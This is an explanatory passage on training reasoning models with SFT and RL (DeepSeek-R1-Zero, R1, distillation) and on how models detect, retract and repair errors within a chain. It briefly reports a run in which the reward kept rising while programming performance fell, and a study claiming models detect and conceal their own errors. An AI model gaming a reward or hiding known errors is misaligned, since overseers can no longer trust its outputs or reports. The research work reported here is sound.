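DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the model trained by RL alone, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer, each between tags. Each training step used 16 chains for each of 32 problems. Over 10,400 steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and majority voting raised the final score to 86.7%. The run took 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and renting them for that long would cost about $202,000.

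The chains grew longer throughout training, though the reward was not based on length. DeepSeek-AI also counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", which became five to seven times as common. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000. DeepSeek-AI presents the surge as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to rethink. However, some of the surge may come from a change at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the maximum chain length to 65,536 tokens and both accuracy and length jumped.

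R1-Zero wrote chains that were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It also did poorly on tasks outside its training. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about the form of its answer, it scored 46.6%, while the finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3%.

The base model had no SFT before RL, but its pretraining data already included examples of reasoning. The data contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek-AI says that this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from. To rule out imitation of earlier reasoning models, the team also ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. After RL, the model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. So RL can improve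 reasoning without exposure to o1-style chains, although a score alone doesn't show that the model learned to check itself.

### Where SFT enters DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 was meant to keep R1-Zero's ability and be pleasant to use. Its training alternated between SFT and RL:

| Stage | Source of the training text | AIME 2024 afterwards | IF-Eval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on thousands of "cold-start" traces | R1-Zero, with rewriting by people and DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0% | 71.7% |
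| RL on reasoning problems | The model being trained | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| SFT on about 800,000 samples | Mostly the model from the previous stage | 78.1% | 78.1% |
| RL on reasoning and general tasks | The model being trained | 79.8% | 83.3% |

According to the paper's supplement, R1-Zero found the solutions in the cold-start traces, and people then edited the reasoning with help from language models. R1-Zero attempted each problem several times, and the team kept chains that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then used the rewritten traces as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary chat model, tidied the formatting and translated mixed-language chains into the language of the question.

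DeepSeek-AI did this editing mainly for commercial reasons. It believed that users prefer reasoning in the first person, and R1-Zero tended to write "we" or use no pronoun. DeepSeek-R1 writes "I" more often. DeepSeek-AI warns that this may lead users to trust the model too much, and attributes the vivid style to "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" rather than human-like intelligence. A chain of thought that sounds like a person thinking aloud is therefore poor evidence that the model learned that style from people thinking aloud.

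In the first RL stage, the model also earned a reward for the share of words in the right language. This made chains easier to read, but in a separate test on a smaller model it slightly lowered performance. For the second round of SFT, DeepSeek-AI went back to the base model instead of continuing from the RL-trained one. It fine-tuned the base model on about 600,000 reasoning samples with correct responses and 200,000 samples of other tasks such as writing and translation. Many of the non-reasoning samples came from DeepSeek-V3's own training set. DeepSeek-AI says that people helped to create data for tasks with no reliable reward, so human writing may have played a larger part in that data.

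In the last stage, DeepSeek-AI added rewards from networks trained to predict which responses people prefer, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps. In an experiment with such a reward, the model's reward kept rising while its performance on programming problems fell.

### Do human traces limit a model?

DeepSeek-AI omitted supervised fine-tuning from R1-Zero's training because it suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". The paper argues that a model that imitates people can't do better than its examples, and that written solutions often leave out the reflection and checking a model needs to learn.

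The second reason fits the experiments in the previous section, where finished solutions made poor training data. The first applies only to SFT without subsequent RL, because RL rewards any chain that reaches the right answer, whether or not a person would have written it. Human examples could still hinder RL by making other approaches so improbable that the model never tries them, but that is a claim about RL after SFT, which R1-Zero did not test.

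R1-Zero shows that a model can reach a high level without fine-tuning on human traces. Showing that such traces hold a model back would require running the same RL on a second copy of the base model, fine-tuned on human traces first, and the paper reports no such run. The closest comparison is with DeepSeek-R1, which started from traces edited to sound more human. R1 did slightly better on the AIME, but R1-Zero scored higher on GPQA (75.8% to 71.5%) and on problems from a Chinese mathematics olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). The human style might explain R1's lower scores, but R1 also trained on general tasks, had the language reward, and could write only half as many tokens per chain as R1-Zero in its later training, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

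### What a model needs before RL

RL can only reinforce what a model already writes sometimes. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, a group of 16 chains has an 81% chance of containing at least one success. At 1% the chance is 15%, and at 0.01% it is under 0.2%. In one experiment in *How Fast Should a Model Commit to Supervision?* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters received no reward at any step of GRPO, so training left it effectively unchanged.

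The same logic applies to habits such as checking. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, compared two 3-billion-parameter base models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. Both had identical RL training on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, to reach 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4, a player can use (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The models started at similarly low accuracy, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

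Gandhi and colleagues looked for four habits in the models' text:

- *verification*, or checking a result;
- *backtracking*, or dropping an approach that has failed;
- *subgoal setting*, or aiming for an intermediate result first;
- *backward chaining*, or working back from the target.

Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before RL began. To test whether this explained the gap, the team had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that showed chosen habits, and fine-tuned Llama on them before RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. Fine-tuning on solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked equally well. Chains filled with placeholder tokens left Llama at 30–35%, so extra length did not cause the improvement.

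When the examples contained all four habits, RL increased backtracking and verification and reduced the other two. But Qwen later shifted from explicit verification to a terser style. It tried one combination after another until it hit the target, without writing that 8 × 35 is 280, "which is too high".

The habits can also come from ordinary text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages that showed the habits, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions, thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's pretraining on the result. After RL, this Llama performed about as well as Qwen. A control version, trained on the same amount of rewritten mathematics but with few of the habits, improved little. This is good evidence that the habits cause the improvement, at least in small models playing Countdown, a game solved mostly by trying combinations and checking them.

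### Reflection before any reasoning training

How often base models appear to reflect depends on what researchers count. Gandhi and colleagues had a language model label the habits, and found them in Qwen's text without any special training. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) counted particular words, and found that the larger base model Qwen2.5-32B hardly ever wrote "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively" on AIME problems. Both results can be true, since a model can check a sum without using any of those words, and Countdown, the task Gandhi and colleagues used, lends itself to trial and error more than AIME problems do.

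RL can reinforce a behavior even if it is rare at first. If 5% of a model's chains contain a check, more than half of all groups of 16 chains will include at least one that does. RL can then make checking more common if chains with a check are correct more often than chains without one.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much earlier exposure is necessary. They trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Problems with the same arithmetic could have different settings, such as a zoo or a school. In pretraining, one setting appeared in problems of every length and the other only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. RL then used both settings equally.

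When the rarer setting made up 0.1% of pretraining or less, RL failed to transfer the model's skills to it. With 1%, the model could solve problems in that setting with as many as 20 operations, given 128 attempts. This exposure is "minimal" as a proportion, but 1% of a ten-billion-token pretraining set is still 100 million tokens. Zhang and colleagues also found that RL worked best on problems that were slightly beyond those in pretraining but that the model could occasionally solve. The section on exploration discusses whether RL widens or narrows what a model can solve.

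### How much backtracking to teach first

If a model rarely backtracks, developers can teach it to do so through SFT before RL. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of backtracking in the training traces for Countdown, Sudoku and Arc-1D puzzles. In Arc-1D, the model has to work out how a row of cells changes. Programs wrote the traces, rather than people or models. For each backtrack, the program took a wrong branch, returned to the last valid decision and continued from there.

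| Puzzle | Backtracks per trace | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1% | 94.1% | 91.5% |
| Arc-1D | 1 | 86.9% | 92.1% | 85.3% |
| Arc-1D | 2 | 86.1% | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Arc-1D | 3 | 84.8% | 91.4% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9% | 38.6% | 37.6% |
| Countdown | 1 | 69.7% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
| Countdown | 2 | 60.8% | 57.7% | 48.2% |
| Countdown | 3 | 32.4% | 31.4% | 44.4% |
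| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Sudoku | 1 | 0.0% | 20.8% | 23.4% |
| Sudoku | 5 | 28.9% | 32.1% | 25.2% |
| Sudoku | 10 | 0.0% | 28.0% | 26.9% |

The figures are accuracies after both SFT and RL. The best amount of backtracking differs between puzzles, and the pattern is consistent across the three models. Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles call for more backtracking, but difficulty may not be the reason. QwQ-32B, which they tested for comparison, scored lower on Arc-1D (24.0%) than on Countdown (51.5%), although they rank Arc-1D as easier. Solving Arc-1D means choosing from a small set of transformations, which the traces demonstrate directly, so the model may have little left to search for. The two zeros for Qwen2.5-3B on Sudoku also show that this training can be unstable.

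RL without SFT improved the models on many other puzzles, mostly with chains that never backtracked. But on Sudoku, the average reward stayed at 0.1. The reward was 0.1 for the correct format plus 0.9 for the correct answer, so the model had learned only to format its answers. It also could not generate its own SFT examples, because it never solved a Sudoku.

### Distillation against direct RL

For smaller models, distillation, or training on a strong teacher's outputs, has usually worked better than RL from the base model. DeepSeek-AI first tried RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Neither improved meaningfully on the AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their chains grew longer. The team later trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps. That model scored 47.0% on the 2024 AIME, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%.

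Hu and colleagues needed far fewer traces than the 800,000 samples used to train that model. They collected all 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, had DeepSeek-R1 write one trace for each, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on all the traces, including those with wrong answers. They compared the result with three public models that other teams had trained from the same base by RL alone.

| Training | Problems used | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA |
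|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 16.8% | 8.3% | 1.9% | 34.9% |
| RL (SimpleRL) | 8,000 | 27.3% | 10.2% | 5.4% | 48.4% |
| RL (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | 57,000 | 41.9% | 33.3% | 20.9% | 57.7% |
| RL (DAPO) | 17,000 | 50.6% | 32.9% | 13.8% | 48.7% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1 traces | 920 | 61.2% | 50.0% | 34.6% | 60.0% |

The distilled model scored highest on every test, though its lead on the science questions of GPQA was small. It had trained on past AIME problems, which are good preparation for the AIME, but some of the RL models had also trained on a number of them.

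Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to style of reasoning. The distilled model often expressed doubt about its own reasoning and tried other approaches, as DeepSeek-R1 does. The RL models, like the base model, mostly set out a plan and followed it. RL changed how often they used some mathematical terms, but barely increased their use of words that the base model rarely wrote, such as "alternatively". When Hu and colleagues blocked such words in the distilled model, its accuracy fell somewhat and it made the same moves in other words.

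RL can make a rare word common, as it did with "wait" in R1-Zero, which almost never wrote the word at first. The size of the base model may explain the difference, since DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters. Length of training is less likely to explain it, because DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model for about as many steps as R1-Zero, and that model still performed far worse than the distilled one.

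The comparison also leaves out most of the compute that distillation depends on. The 920 traces were easy to produce because DeepSeek-AI had already run RL on a much larger model. Distillation passes on the results of that RL, so someone still has to train the first teacher.

### How developers combine SFT and RL in 2026

Developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, now generally use both SFT and RL. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual order as SFT first, to establish the form of a chain, and then RL. It notes that Alibaba trained Qwen3 with SFT on long chains and then with RL on problems with checkable answers, much as DeepSeek trained R1. The distinction between the two methods is also becoming less clear. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Solar Open's SFT data included successful chains from preliminary RL runs.

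*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the older recipe's final RL stage on mixed tasks with on-policy distillation. DeepSeek-AI first trained separate specialist models for different domains, each with SFT followed by GRPO, and then used them as teachers to merge their abilities into one model. It also trained specialists with different length penalties during RL to create different levels of reasoning effort. For tasks without a checkable answer, the model itself judged responses against written criteria, which reduced the need for human ratings.

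SFT can also come last. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of six open models, three of which had SFT after RL. Two others had SFT but no RL. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the SFT data, including the tasks. For much of the training, the developers kept traces with wrong answers, a choice that the experiments on damaged traces would support.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable recipes for their leading models. Even for o1, OpenAI did not disclose the training data or the order of the training stages. Outsiders therefore don't know whether these companies fine-tuned their models on reasoning traces written by people, how many traces came from other models, or how much SFT took place before RL.

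## How a model corrects itself within a chain

Fine-tuning and RL can both make a model write "wait" more often, but writing the word doesn't by itself correct an error. The model has to detect the error, retract it and repair it. *Detection* means identifying an earlier statement as wrong. *Retraction* means writing that the statement no longer holds. *Repair* means replacing the statement with a correct one and redoing whatever depended on the old one. In the prime-number example, the model detected its error by writing 7 × 13 = 91, retracted "four" and repaired the count to three.

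Retraction matters because the wrong statement stays in the stream. If the model adds a correct statement without retracting the wrong one, later tokens depend on both.

In many checks, the model recalculates a result, gets the same number and moves on without correcting anything. Fixing an error also isn't self-correction if a program ran the model's code and returned an error message, because the program detected the error.

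Early research on self-correction mostly had models review their finished answers rather than correct themselves partway through. In 2023, Huang and colleagues found that models could not correct their reasoning this way without outside feedback, and that trying could make answers worse, according to *Cross-Context Review* (2026). A later survey by Kamoi and colleagues found no successful case using feedback from prompted models, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. These results predate reasoning models. A reasoning model can check a step before building on it, and RL has rewarded chains in which such checks led to the right answer.

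### Why a check can be easier than the first attempt

One reason a network can catch a mistake it has just made is that recognising a right answer is often easier than finding one. Noam Brown of OpenAI calls this a generator-verifier gap in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A Sudoku, for example, is hard to fill in but easy to check. There is no such gap when naming the capital of Bhutan, because someone who doesn't know the answer can't check a suggestion either.

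Writing a claim down also changes what the network has to compute. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with models trained only on artificial school math problems. Each problem defines quantities in terms of one another, such as the number of backpacks in a film studio, and the solution must calculate them in an order that works. The models' most common mistake is to start on a quantity before its inputs are available. To choose what to calculate next, the model has to compare all the quantities at once. Once it has written "Define Central High's Film Studio as", it can attend to just that quantity and its inputs.

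Ye and colleagues tested this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal vectors. Across all possible quantities, the probe was 99% accurate at telling whether the quantity just named could be calculated yet. But when the model had made a mistake, the probe detected it only about 60% of the time. A check by the same network is therefore not independent of the mistake, and the errors a model makes tend to be hard for it to detect.

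### How errors compound

Before o1, people commonly argued that next-token predictors were bound to fail at long reasoning. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this argument in a 2023 talk with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) states that the argument assumes each step is correct with the same probability p, whatever happened before, and that the model never corrects an error. Under these assumptions, all n steps are correct with probability pⁿ. With a 2% error rate per step, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only 13% of the time.

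Researchers at OpenAI had similar doubts. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Hunter Lightman recalls waiting a long time for a model to backtrack and expecting never to see it, because he thought language models "just kind of predict next token, predict next token". He changed his mind when a model developed on the way to o1 beat the team's earlier systems on mathematics tests and its chains contained retractions like "Wait, this is wrong". A model that predicts the next token can still backtrack by generating tokens that retract an earlier step.

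Correction changes the sum a great deal. If the model catches and repairs nine in ten errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.2%, and 82% of 100-step chains end up correct. By Sinha and colleagues' formula, the length at which a chain has an even chance of success is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

This is about 34 steps at an error rate of 2% and about 346 steps at 0.2%.

The 82% figure assumes that errors are independent, that every repair is right and that the model never "corrects" a step that was right already. A slightly longer formula allows for failures of the last two assumptions. Let e be the error rate per step, d the share of errors the model detects, r the share of those it repairs correctly, and f the share of correct steps it wrongly changes. The error rate that remains is

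$$e' = e(1 - dr) + (1 - e)f$$

| Self-correction | Remaining error rate | All 100 steps correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| Detects 9 in 10 errors, repairs all of those | 0.2% | 82% |
| Detects 6 in 10 errors, repairs all of those | 0.8% | 45% |
| Detects 9 in 10 errors, repairs half of those | 1.1% | 33% |
| Detects 9 in 10 errors, repairs all of those, but spoils 1% of correct steps | 1.18% | 31% |

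Correct steps outnumber errors by 49 to 1, so even a low rate of false alarms does a lot of damage. If the model repairs nine in ten errors but spoils more than about 1.8% of correct steps, checking adds more errors than it removes.

If errors are not independent, the 13% can be too low. Suppose that half of all chains are on easy problems and contain no errors, while the other half have an error rate of 4%. The average is still 2%, but 51% of chains are entirely correct. A mistake also need not affect the answer if the model later drops the approach that contained it.

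### Errors that lead to more errors

Errors may also depend on each other in a more harmful way, with one making the next more likely. To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn of a conversation, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning, and nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Without a chain of thought, though, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error by turn 15 in more than half of its runs.

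Sinha and colleagues then edited the conversation to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The larger that share, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect when the history was correct, but they also got worse as errors were added. The researchers call this effect *self-conditioning*. It probably happens because next-token prediction favours text that resembles what came before, so a series of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

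Self-conditioning does not change the 13% figure, because that figure counts only chains without errors. It matters once an error has occurred. An error stays in the text even after the model retracts it, so self-conditioning matters for every chain in which the model tries to correct itself.

Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that RL may train models to aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern. But the chains from earlier turns were no longer in the text, and the new chains did not refer back to the earlier answers. The experiment shows that a new chain can avoid being affected by errors in old answers, but it did not test errors within the chain the model is still writing.

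Long chains do not fail as quickly as the simple argument implies. Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, failed with four words, while DeepSeek-R1 managed more than 100 and OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176. By the compounding formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. This test is easier than a proof of the same length because a model can add numbers in any order.

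### Training on mistakes

Ordinary text contains few examples of self-correction, because people usually delete their mistakes before publishing. To test whether adding such examples to pretraining would help, Ye and colleagues used a program to insert mistakes into the solutions to their artificial problems. At each step, with a set probability, the program inserted the name of a quantity that could not be calculated yet, then a token meaning "back", then a correct step. With a probability of 50%, a solution contained about as many mistakes as correct steps.

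Models trained on solutions containing mistakes were more accurate than models trained on error-free solutions, even though they saw fewer problems in the same number of tokens. The training problems needed at most 15 operations. On test problems with 23 operations, training on mistakes raised accuracy from 78% to about 94%. On a harder set with 32 operations, it raised accuracy from about 85% to 94%.

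After this training, the model still mostly wrote correct steps, because at each step a correct continuation was much more common in the training data than any particular mistake. When the program inserted mistakes with a probability of 20%, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. Ye and colleagues also tested a version that excluded the wrong words from the loss, so that the model would not learn to write them, and found that this was generally unnecessary.

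Ye and colleagues also tried correction without training on mistakes. They took a model trained on error-free solutions and had it write a sentence again whenever a probe flagged a mistake. This raised accuracy only from 78% to about 80%. They conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from detecting one. However, the same procedure worked much better with a perfect detector, so training on mistakes may help partly by improving detection.

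LoRA fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small set of added parameters, failed to teach correction to a model pretrained on error-free solutions. This appears to conflict with the experiments in which LoRA was enough to teach a Qwen model to write long chains. The results may differ because the pretraining data for Ye and colleagues' models contained no corrections of any kind, whereas web pretraining data probably contains many, in forum threads for example.

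In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a 250-million-parameter model on the number game Countdown. For each of 500,000 problems, a program searched for a solution using one of 12 simple strategies, and the team wrote out the whole search as text. Only 57% of the searches succeeded. They trained a second model on the shortest correct solution to each of the same problems. On new problems, the model trained on searches solved 51.3%, compared with 25.7% for the model trained on solutions. After further training on its own successful attempts or with RL, the search model solved 36% of a set of problems that the original strategies had failed to solve.

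The comparison doesn't measure self-correction alone. A model that writes out a search can try many combinations within its 4,096 tokens, while one that writes only a solution gets a single try. A dead end in Countdown also isn't an error in the usual sense, because every calculation leading to it may be right. The search model did make about two arithmetic errors per search, which shows that a chain can succeed without being entirely correct.

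### The self-correction blind spot

When a model leaves an error uncorrected, it may be unable to recognise the error, or it may be able to but not do so. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these cases by showing a model the same error in two places. In one test, the user's message states that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model objects. In the other, the same statement is at the start of the model's own reply, and the model lets it stand. Tsui measured how often the final answer was right in each case, and defined the *blind spot* as

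$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

Tsui tested models on trivial questions, school word problems and harder mathematics. Across 14 models that were not trained to reason at length, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. In reasoning models it was small or negative.

The training data seems to be the cause. Tsui counted words such as "wait", "but" and "however" in public datasets. The typical example contained none in ordinary fine-tuning sets, but 30 in one set of traces generated by reasoning models and 170 in another. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 5,306 such traces reduced its blind spot by 76%. Over 98% of these traces were not about mathematics, but the benefit carried over to mathematical problems, so the model had probably learned a general habit.

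Adding "Wait" after the error worked even better and needed no training. It reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and brought most ordinary models close to their reasoning counterparts:

| Model and its reasoning counterpart | Ordinary model | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 and phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% |
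| Qwen3-14B, reasoning off and on | 11.7% | 86.8% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | 4.5% | 79.3% | 89.4% |

Every problem in the benchmark contains an error, so prompting the model to recheck with "Wait" is always appropriate there. In ordinary use, most statements are correct, which may be why forcing s1 to continue with "Wait" helped so little.

Errors inserted by someone else are also easier to catch than a model's own. Tsui collected mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, then showed each mistake to the model in a user's message. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them and may not have been able to recognise the rest.

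### Right answers after uncorrected errors

A right final answer doesn't prove that the chain corrected an error. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, started each chain with a faulty calculation such as 3 + 4 = 6 and let the model continue. They then compared the chain's conclusion with the model's final answer. On school word problems, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error within the chain in less than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, the chain ended on a wrong result but the final answer was right. In one case, the chain concluded that the answer was $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18.

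These models correct the error without retracting it. They may be solving the problem again when they write the answer. Phan and colleagues tried to rule this out by hiding the question from the model and making the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". The models still corrected the error, but a chain can repeat enough of the question for the model to start again from there. Another model, Qwen3-4B, openly corrected itself much more often, in 43% of the school problems and 82% of harder ones.

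The effect almost disappeared when the models had made the errors themselves. Phan and colleagues report that at most 1.9% of all chains, including the correct ones, were wrong but led to a right answer. As a share of only the wrong chains on the school problems, that works out to between 5% and 11%, depending on the model, which is still far below the rate for planted errors.

### Checks that only confirm

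In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied how often reasoning models' own checks find anything. They collected chains from four models on competition mathematics and had GPT-5 label each step. Steps in which the model comments on its own reasoning often made up a third of a chain or more. In all four models, these steps were most common on MATH-500, whose competition problems are easier than the AIME's, so harder problems do not reliably prompt more of them.

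In Qwen3-8B's chains, 40% to 58% of these comments were checks of an earlier result, and most of the rest were changes of approach. Between 85% and 95% of the checks confirmed the result.

That figure is weak evidence of how good the checks are. If 2% of steps are wrong, even a perfect check applied to every step would confirm the result 98% of the time. The labels do not measure what share of errors the checks catch, which one would need to know to judge them. Long and colleagues' second experiment is more informative. Whenever the model began a check, their system looked up similar checks from earlier chains. If those had nearly always confirmed the result, it inserted a short instruction to move on. This cut the number of tokens by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy, so many of the checks were unnecessary, though a model may still need the others.

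### Right answers changed to wrong ones

False alarms do occur in real chains. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, ran s1 and a DeepSeek-R1 distilled model of the same size on 60 AIME problems. They forced each chain to stop at lengths from 500 to 16,000 tokens, adding "Wait" if the model tried to finish early, and recorded the answer at each length. They then read 80 cases in which a right answer had turned into a wrong one:

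| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model reconsidered the right answer and rejected it | 54 |
| The model tried another method and made an error in it | 16 |
| The text became repetitive and unfocused | 10 |

In one of the 54 cases, the model correctly counted 220 possibilities. It then wrote that it might have counted some of them twice, and changed the answer to 198.

The study is less clear about how common such changes are. The R1 model's accuracy peaked at 55.8% with 12,000 tokens and fell to 54.9% with 16,000, a difference of about half a problem out of 60. The published counts of changed answers also contradict the paper's definition, which says each count covers all changes from a given length up to 16,000 tokens. The counts should therefore shrink as the starting length grows, but the number of harmful changes rises from 31 to 83. Zhou and colleagues found a similar decline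 in long chains they had not forced to continue. However, models write longer chains on harder problems, so reconsidering may not have caused that decline.

*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *answer drift* for chains that reach the right answer but end on a wrong one. Standard GRPO gives the whole chain a negative advantage, including the part that led to the right answer. Lee and colleagues instead split each chain at the points where the model states an answer. They reward segments that end in a right answer and penalise those that end in a wrong one, with a smaller reward each time the model only confirms a right answer.

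A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 57.5% accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.0% under standard GRPO. Adding the method to a newer variant of GRPO raised the average from 58.1% to 59.5%. Compared with standard GRPO, the method also roughly doubled the number of contradictions that the model noted and then resolved in correct chains. But on the 2025 AIME, where drift was most common, adding the method to the newer variant lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 47.5%.

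### What the network registers before "wait"

A model's internal activations might indicate an error before the text of the chain does. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The probes could predict whether the model's next intermediate answer would be correct before the model finished writing it, and they became more accurate as the model got closer to the answer.

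In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that models detect their own errors and conceal them. They measured how often a probe gives a wrong chain a higher error score than a right one, where guessing would give 50%. For Qwen2.5-3B, an ordinary chat model, the probe reached 95% at the end of the chain and 79% after the first step. A classifier that saw only the text of the first step reached 59%. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe reached 85% and 69% at the same two points.

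But a probe could score well just by detecting hard problems, on which most chains fail. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared right and wrong chains for the same problem. The wrong chains got higher error scores in several ordinary models but not in the reasoning model, for which only 14 problems had chains of both kinds. For reasoning models, the study therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects a signal of error or only of difficulty.

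Detecting errors was also not enough to fix them. Yuan and colleagues simulated perfect detection by having two ordinary Qwen models revise only their wrong answers. Accuracy rose by one percentage point, from 60% to 61% in one model and from 70% to 71% in the other. Shifting the models' internal vectors away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most four points. The researchers did not repeat these experiments on the reasoning model, whose training may have made it better at correcting errors. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) adds that the first wrong step is not necessarily the one after which the model can no longer recover, so a probe that finds one may miss the other.

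*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (Troitskii, Pal and colleagues, 2025) finds a small set of internal features that make "wait" more or less likely as the next token. Changing these features also changed the model's reasoning. Some features led it to start again or double-check, and others to recall a fact or express uncertainty. So the network's state just before "wait" influences what kind of passage follows, and only some of those passages are about errors. *Oops, Wait* (2026) links a similar distinction to whether "wait" appears before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. Before the jump, "wait" tends to open a new line of thought, while after it, "wait" tends to introduce a check of what the model has already found.

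Phan and colleagues come closest to linking a model's detection of an error to the word "wait". They compared the model's internal vectors in two sets of runs that both ended in the right answer, one with an error planted in the chain and one without, and looked up which tokens the average difference made more likely. In the largest R1 model, the top token was "Wait", followed by English and Chinese words for "but" and "however". In Qwen3-4B, the list began with "wrongly" and "Nope". Adding this difference to the vectors made the models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. Phan and colleagues measured the difference while the models were writing their final answers after planted errors, so it is still unclear whether the same signal comes before "wait" when a model has made the mistake itself.

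## How chains get stuck in loops and how loops are detected

A model that doubts a result may go over it again, doubt it again and carry on like this until it runs out of tokens. In such a *loop*, the text grows but the reasoning makes no progress. Loops take three main forms:

- In a *verbatim loop*, the model repeats the same text.
- In a *reworded loop*, it repeats the same idea in different words.
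- In a *restart loop*, it goes back to an earlier point, makes the same mistake as before and reaches the same dead end.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of all three from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on QwQ-32B's traces in Guha and colleagues' project. One AIME problem concerns eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the four digits in odd places must sum to 18, and so must the four in even places. It then left out the last digit and required the other three digits in even places to sum to 18, which would make the last digit 0. It identified the contradiction, started again and made the same mistake about five more times. Later in the same chain, it entered a verbatim loop, repeating "7+6+4=17, 7+5+5=no" until the end.

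In another problem, twelve letters form six two-letter words, each with its letters in alphabetical order. The model kept rewording the statement that each word consists of its two letters in order. Its sentences grew more alike until it was repeating a single one.

### What feedback does to a repetition

A model can detect a loop from the repeated text in its context, but that text also makes more repetition likely. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect with errors, where earlier ones lead to new ones. Pipis and colleagues tracked the probability of the most likely next token in two looping chains. It looked normal when the loop began and rose towards 1 as the loop continued.

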